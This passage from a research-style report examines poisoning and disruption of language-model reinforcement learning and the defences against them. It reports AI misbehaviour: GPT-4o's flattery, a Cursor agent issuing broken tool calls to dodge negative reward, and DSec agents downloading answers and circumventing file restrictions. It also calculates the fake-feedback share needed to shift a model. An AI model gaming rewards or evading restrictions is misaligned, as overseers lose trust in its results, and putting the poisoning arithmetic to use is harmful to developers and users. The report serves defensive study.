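OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy episode involved training but no attacker. On 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and within days users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so OpenAI could not attribute the whole effect to the ratings.

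OpenAI had released the model because offline evaluations looked good and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. A model trained on ratings that an attacker had shifted in the same direction would have passed the same checks. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a small extra reward had a similar side effect, teaching a model to say goodbye too often.

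Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on user behaviour much more frequently. Its post *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a version, records which suggestions people accept, updates the model and releases it again, and collecting the data for one step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If people accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

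0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when it expects people to accept it more than 25% of the time.

This rule allows a rough estimate of the share of fake users an attack would need. Suppose honest programmers accept a poor suggestion 20% of the time, which is below the 25% needed to make showing it worthwhile. If a share s of the users in that situation are attackers who always accept, the acceptance rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8s, which exceeds 25% once s passes 6.25%. That share is hard to reach in a common situation but much easier in a rare one, such as code that uses an obscure library. The calculation assumes that Cursor counts every acceptance equally and does not remove suspicious accounts.

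In *Improving Composer through Real-Time RL* (2026), Cursor applied the same approach to its coding agent and released new versions as often as every five hours. According to the post, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid tool call. The agent learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. No outsider was involved, but the episode matters for fault quarantine because it shows that a model can exploit a rule about which rollouts to drop. The previous section described the same risk for crashes that an agent causes itself.

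### Compromised suppliers and overloaded services

Attackers have reached AI developers through shared software. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public registry under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a library many developers use to train neural networks. For about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch for Linux could receive the malicious package, which copied files and system details from their machines. In March 2026, attackers published altered releases of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to language models from many companies. These releases stole passwords and access keys.

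Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training material for AI developers, told TechCrunch that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. *Wired* then reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. A compromise at a data vendor is especially serious because the vendor's staff produce the tasks and grading rules that models learn from. The public accounts concerned stolen information and did not show that anyone had altered training data, but the same access could have let an intruder do so, because a vendor's credentials may allow writing files as well as reading them.

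Denial-of-service attacks have mostly hit developers' public services. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT outages in November 2023 to abnormal traffic that resembled such an attack. DeepSeek limited new registrations in January 2025 and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Neither company reported that its training had stopped, and a developer can keep training machines separate from the public service. Developers who rely on another company's model as a judge, as Yang and colleagues did, have less protection because an attack on that company could halt their training.

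### The missing confirmed case

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an adversary degrading a developer's reinforcement-learning run. The closest are OpenAI's update, which changed a model through user signals but involved no adversary, and the LiteLLM incident, in which attackers altered the software but were not shown to have changed any training.

The absence of a confirmed attack is weak evidence that none has happened, because developers may not notice one. The KwaiKAT team at first mistook accidental sandbox faults for a problem with its algorithm, even though nobody had tried to hide them. A backdoor can leave ordinary test scores unchanged. A developer who does find corrupted data may still be unable to tell sabotage from a broken page or a site protecting its advertising.

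The developer would then have to publish the finding, which could embarrass it, reveal how it trains its models and encourage imitators. Suppose adversaries had damaged five runs, and each developer had a 20% chance of recognising the attack and, if it did, a 50% chance of disclosing it. Each attack would have a 10% chance of becoming public, so the chance that none did would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These inputs are guesses, but the result stays high for any plausible values if attacks are hard to detect and developers are reluctant to disclose them.

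Attackers might publicise a success, and activists such as Poison Fountain's supporters would have good reason to, but they usually cannot tell whether a developer collected their text, a filter removed it or the model became worse. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against large, visible disruptions, such as a long shutdown of a major training run, than against small changes to what a model learned.

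## Defences for developers of publicly exposed systems

The evidence for defences comes from theory, laboratory attacks and the handling of accidental faults, because there is no confirmed attack on a training run. A developer can train on copies instead of live sources, check incoming material, limit how much any one outsider contributes, use learning methods that tolerate some corruption, and test each version before release. Researchers have measured the expense or loss of skill that several of these measures cause, but have seldom tested them against an attacker.

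### Training on copies of websites

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, built VeriEnv, a system that replaces live websites with working copies. A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 uses screenshots of a site to write a program that imitates it, with its own database. The system then generates tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio, along with a short program that looks up the correct answer in the database. Training therefore doesn't need the live site, and ordinary code judges the answers instead of another company's model.

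The copies run with outside network access switched off, so nobody can refuse a request, overload a site or change a page during training. Building a copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The method failed on 39 of 136 sites, most often because the coding agent left out a start-up script or the system could not generate tasks. Four graduate students checked a sample and found that functions such as logging in worked about 90% of the time, search worked 81% of the time, and the verifier judged task completion correctly in 76% of cases. Chae and colleagues blame most of the wrong verdicts on database resets that filled the site with different data, and say that running the validation program again reliably detects them.

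A stored archive of pages is a simpler kind of copy. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, trained search agents on ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of web pages from 2022, and tested them with live web search. Each model first imitated 6,300 successful sessions recorded from a stronger model, then trained with a variant of GRPO on 10,000 synthetic questions. The agents could only send search queries and read the returned passages, so they never had to click buttons or fill in forms.

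The table compares success rates before and after training. The figures for live search are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt sites | Self-hosted sites (WebArena-Lite) | Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Rebuilt sites | Self-hosted sites (WebArena-Lite) | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Rebuilt sites | Live sites (Mind2Web-Online) | Qwen3-4B | 13.2% | 20.5% |
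| Rebuilt sites | Live sites (Mind2Web-Online) | Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Stored pages | Live search | Qwen3-1.7B | 43.9% | 66.0% |
| Stored pages | Live search | Qwen3-4B | 59.8% | 71.3% |

Skills learned on copies carry over to the live web, but not all of the gains come from reinforcement learning. Chae and colleagues let the model attempt each task, kept the successful attempts and trained it to imitate them, leaving reinforcement learning for future work. In the stored-page experiment, imitation had already raised the smaller model to 55.2%, and reinforcement learning added another 10.8 points.

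Neither team trained an otherwise identical model on the live web, so how much training on copies reduces performance is unknown. Chae and colleagues came closest by comparing their method with an earlier one that trains on the original sites. Their model improved more, but the earlier method also used vaguer tasks and a model as judge. Coelho and colleagues report that their agents did slightly worse than an earlier system of the same size on a multilingual web benchmark, and attribute this to training only in English.

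The live-site results also leave out 80 of the benchmark's 300 tasks because their sites blocked web agents. Training on copied sites avoids these blocks, but the finished agent will still meet them, with no practice in handling them.

### Poison inside a copy

A copy of a website can preserve any poisoned content that was there when the developer made it. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, about eight pages per million, an archive of ten million pages would include about 80 with injected instructions. A site can also recognise the program making the copy and send it a different version.

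Rebuilding a site from screenshots should remove hidden text, because the coding agent does not receive the page's code. The agent still sees visible text, and it can write files and run commands, so an injected instruction could in principle lead it to alter the environment. Chae and colleagues warn that rebuilt sites may carry over biased or unsafe content, but they did not test an injection.

Using a frozen copy of the pages still weakens the attacker, who has to act before the copy is made and cannot respond to the model's progress. The developer can search the whole copy, and a page deleted from it stays deleted. ClueWeb22 also predates campaigns such as Poison Fountain. But old copies lack recent information, and any poison the developer misses will reach every rollout that reads the page.

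Coelho and colleagues' training method also affects both threats. Many systems discard a task when all its rollouts earn the same reward, but this method returns it to the pool. By the end of training, about three-quarters of the useful groups of rollouts came from these returned tasks. On live websites, this would give a task another chance after an outage.

It would also give Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks more chances to work, since they have no effect until at least one rollout complies with the harmful request. If the model complies in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one compliant rollout is 3.9% in a group of four and 33% across ten groups. The method limits the damage by removing a task from the pool once the model has learned from it.

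### Checking packages, tasks and environments

Even a developer who copies every website will probably use other people's software. Pinning a package fixes the exact version that the system installs. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and an installer that checks hashes rejects any file that differs from the one the developer approved. A provenance record lists where a file came from, who built it and what they built it from.

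These checks work best against attackers who replace something a developer already uses. A developer who had pinned an earlier LiteLLM release would not have installed the altered releases automatically, and a hash check would have rejected the malicious package that took the name of a PyTorch component. Neither measure helps if the approved version is malicious. Pinned software also misses security fixes until somebody updates it, and the developer still needs a local copy in case the package becomes unavailable.

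*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that combines several of these measures. It pins dependencies when it builds an environment, stops immediately if the set-up fails, and makes the grading tools read-only. It also stores the packages that the tests need inside each task's environment, so a registry outage should not change the grading result the way losing internet access did in Yan and colleagues' tests.

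A 35-billion-parameter model trained in this system improved from 64.0% to 70.4% on a software-repair benchmark with one agent program, and by 5.8 and 9.4 points with two others. The safeguards therefore allow useful training, but these scores do not measure protection against a hostile publisher. Such safeguards may be uncommon. Du and colleagues compared 11 training frameworks and judged that only their own fully protected against reward tampering, while two others did so partially.

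DeepSeek has documented a much larger system. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe a sandbox platform on which a single unit of about 160 machines runs roughly 3 million sandboxes a day. AI agents build many of the training environments on the same platform that later uses them. Several of its controls would also limit outsiders:

- The agents that build environments and the agents that train in them use separate accounts. Before saving an environment, the platform removes leftover data so that reference answers do not remain inside.
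- Published parts of an environment are read-only. Each sandbox writes its changes to a separate layer, so one rollout should not alter the environment for the next.
- Each task has a list of network services that it may reach. A task might have access to Python's package registry but not JavaScript's, and the permissions can change between stages.
- Several machines serve each package mirror, which is a local copy of a registry. If one fails, the network redirects traffic within seconds.

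Huang and colleagues use the separate accounts and the network lists to keep agents from finding answers they should not have, but they introduced the read-only layers to make environments quicker to set up and less resource-intensive to update. Some agents still tried to cheat by using permitted package services to download existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. After the team restricted file access, one agent tried to get around the restriction by swapping the contents of two files at a low level, and damaged the file system. A list of permitted services limits where a rollout can connect, but an attacker who controls one of those services can still send it poisoned data. Huang and colleagues measured the platform's speed and memory use, but not how well these controls work.

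In DSec's layered design, review matters most for the base images. In one week, its lightweight virtual machines used 53,590 task-specific workspaces but only two base images, so altering a base image could affect a large share of rollouts, while altering one workspace would affect few. A compromised base image is easy to replace, however, because the developer rebuilds one layer and leaves the workspaces unchanged.

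Developers can detect poisoning by reading a random sample of outside tasks if a few per cent of them are poisoned. Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to about 8,000 clean ones. A reviewer who reads 100 of them has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned task, though the reviewer must also recognise it. The same check would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining set of billions of words.

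### Limiting any one outsider's influence

A developer who trains on feedback can limit how much each person contributes, because hashes and provenance records cannot show whether a user's vote is honest. The simplest limit is a cap on the number of signals each account can add to a training set. A developer can also choose accounts at random and take one signal from each, so that very active users have no more influence than others.

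I found no published experiment that trains a language model by reinforcement learning with and without such a cap while an attacker votes.

The available evidence for capping each user's records is indirect. The single user simulated by Hillel and colleagues supplied 200 of 2,000 records, which a strict cap would have prevented. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work by Nika and colleagues showing that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them. A cap would make it harder for one user to add that many.

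However, reducing the attacker's share of the data may not reduce the damage in proportion. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises a PoisonBench finding that the effect of poisoned preference data is log-linear in its share. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, each halving reduces the damage by the same amount, so cutting the share from 8% to 4% helps only as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%.

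### A coding assistant retrained every day

Suppose a coding assistant has 100,000 accounts and retrains each day on the suggestions that users accept or reject. Of the 99,000 honest accounts, 90% send 20 signals a day and 10% send 320, for an average of 50. The other 1,000 accounts, or 1%, are hostile and each send 500 signals a day, ten times the honest average. The table shows the hostile accounts' share of the training signal.

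| Daily cap per account | Hostile signals | Honest signals | Hostile share | Honest signals discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 4,950,000 | 9.2% | 0% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,772,000 | 3.5% | 44% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 1.0% | 60% |

Without a cap, 1% of accounts supply 9.2% of the feedback signals. A cap of 20 signals per account reduces their share to 1%, but discards 60% of the honest feedback, all of it from the heaviest users. The developer could instead get the same shares by keeping every signal and giving less weight to those from very active accounts.

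A cap can change what the model learns. Under the reward rule in Cursor's example, a suggestion is worth showing if users accept it more than 25% of the time. If honest users accept a poor suggestion 20% of the time and hostile accounts always accept it, a 9.2% hostile share raises the acceptance rate to 27.3%, and the model learns to show it. With a cap of 100, the rate is 22.8%, and the model learns not to show it.

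This assumes that the hostile accounts spread their signals evenly. If they all target one obscure library that 2% of honest accounts use, a cap on total signals does little. Even if the developer counts only one signal per account for that library, 1,000 hostile accounts would make up about 34% of the total, alongside 1,980 honest ones. The poor suggestion becomes worthwhile at 6.25%, and at least 15,000 honest accounts would have to use the library to keep the hostile share below that. A developer could therefore refuse to train on any situation with too few independent users, but the system would then learn nothing from feedback about rare situations.

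Caps also depend on accounts being hard to create. In the evenly spread case, an attacker needs 660 accounts to reach 6.25% of the signal without a cap and 6,600 with a cap of 20, but this increase matters little if fake accounts cost almost nothing.

### Agreement and delay

Developers can also limit false feedback by requiring agreement from a source that the attacker does not control, such as automated tests. The protection depends on how they combine the sources. Suppose a bad answer gets a false user score of 1 and a quality score of 0.3, while a better answer gets 0.4 and 0.5. With weights of 0.3 for the user score and 0.7 for the quality score, the bad answer gets the higher reward, 0.51 to 0.47. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the better answer gets the higher reward, 0.4 to 0.3.

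Meta used a weighted sum for its heart reactions, and the safety scores still fell somewhat. Blagoev and colleagues came closer to testing agreement by requiring each rollout to satisfy both the verifier and a judge model. This stopped some attacks, but the judge rejected about a quarter of correct, honest solutions. Sources can also miss the same problem. Code that skips a security check may please the programmer and pass every functional test, and this attack worked best in Hillel and colleagues' open-ended tests.

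A delay before feedback enters training gives the developer time to find fake accounts. If investigators identify half of the hostile accounts within a week, waiting a week halves the number of hostile signals. However, the feedback then applies to an older model. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to collect data for each update, so a week's delay could put the feedback roughly 100 updates behind. None of the experiments described here measured this trade-off.

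### What a certificate guarantees

Caps and delays reduce the amount of poisoned data, and some learning methods limit the damage the rest can do. A certificate is a proven upper limit on that damage, whatever the attacker's strategy, as long as certain conditions hold. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates for attackers who watch the learner and adapt. The paper assumes that the attacker supplies each new data point with a fixed probability, that poisoned points stay within a permitted range, and that honest data come from a distribution that does not change.

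A simple example shows why such a limit can exist. Suppose a system estimates an average rating whose true value is 0, and moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new rating. Ratings cannot exceed 1, and the attacker supplies 5% of them. The attacker can therefore raise the estimate by at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step on average, while each update also pulls it back by 1% of its current value. These effects balance at 0.05, so the estimate cannot stay above 0.05 on average, even if the attacker sees every step.

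For more complicated learners, Bose and colleagues use a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. It works like a running account of the damage that the attacker has stored up for later. Suppose that, in every state and for every permitted poisoned point,

damage now + expected change in λ ≤ c.

Over a long run, the changes in λ largely cancel out, so the average damage cannot exceed c. In the rating example, setting λ to 100 times the estimate gives c = 0.05. For other learners, a computer searches for the λ that gives the smallest c.

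Bose and colleagues computed certificates, which limit how much damage poisoning can do, for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which make decisions from a weighted sum of features. They tested the certificates on classifiers that separated pairs of image categories, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and on a linear reward model that predicted human ratings of a language model's answers. In the image tests, three kinds of attack always did less damage than the certified limit. The protection comes from adding noise or keeping the model's weights small. Both can reduce accuracy when there is no attack, so the method chooses settings that balance accuracy against protection.

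These certificates are far from covering a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, and most of the corruption-robust bounds discussed earlier don't cover them either. A model that learns by acting changes its own data as it improves, which breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution. The certificate also covers only the damage the developer chose to measure. If that is error on ordinary inputs, the certificate does not limit the damage from a backdoor. The developer must also know or bound the attacker's share, which is one reason to combine certificates with caps. In the coding-assistant example, the share to certify against would be 9.2% without a cap and 1% with the strictest one.

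### Training across several environments

Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose training an agent in several environments and averaging what it learns, assuming that an attacker cannot poison all of them. They also compare how much rewards vary between environments with the variation expected without an attack, and treat a high ratio of observed to expected variation as a sign of poisoning.

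Suppose an action truly earns 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in five environments. If an attacker lowers the last reward to 0.20, the variance becomes five times as large and the test raises an alarm. The average falls only from 0.60 to 0.50, so the poisoning has less effect than it would on an agent trained in the fifth environment alone. But if the attacker lowers all five rewards by 0.5, the variance does not change and the test does not detect the attack.

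The method therefore suits a developer who trains on many unrelated websites better than one whose environments share a package. It also requires an estimate of normal rewards, which a developer may not have for a new task. Bouhaddi and Adi mention experimental results in their introduction but report none, and they list experiments as future work in their conclusion.

### Testing a release and undoing it

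A release gate is a set of tests that every new version must pass before users receive it. It works best against availability poisoning, but it can miss small losses. If two versions each complete about 60% of 500 test tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the gate cannot reliably detect a drop of less than about 6 points. With daily retraining, a loss of half a point a day would pass every gate and add up to 15 points in a month. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed older one.

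Comparing answers from two versions of a model can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. In 10,000 answers from each of two versions of Meta's model, the word "bye" would have appeared about 72 times in one set and 280 in the other, a far larger difference than chance would explain. Such a comparison might also have caught the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Backdoors can pass both checks because the tests do not contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test set of 10,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. Adding more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the backdoors in Guo and colleagues' models. A developer would need to guess the type of trigger or find the poisoned data.

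When developers discover a problem, the quickest remedy is to roll back to an earlier saved version, or checkpoint. If they know the trigger and the behaviour persists once learned, they can find the last clean checkpoint by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range. This takes about five tests for 30 daily checkpoints.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint loses the honest feedback collected since then, unless the developer removes the hostile signals and retrains on the rest. This requires a record of which account supplied each signal, and keeping such records reduces users' privacy. If the developer retrains without removing the poisoned data, the model may learn the same behaviour again. Continuing to train the compromised model on clean data is a poor substitute for a rollback, since it did not remove the backdoor in *Malice in Agentland*.

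### Guidance from NIST and CISA

US government guidance concentrates on data that developers can store and inspect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks and countermeasures, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that developers can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring ordinary performance measures, but recommends preventing it during training. For data collected from the web, NIST recommends that publishers provide hashes and that developers check the downloaded data against them.

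The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from other countries. The guidance recommends tracking data provenance, using hashes to detect altered files, and digitally signing approved changes.

These recommendations work well for packages, task collections and stored web pages, but less well for live websites, because a page that legitimately changes between visits has no approved hash to compare with. They are also limited for user feedback, since a signature can confirm which account sent a vote but not whether the vote was honest. Neither document gives a figure for how much feedback to accept from one account.
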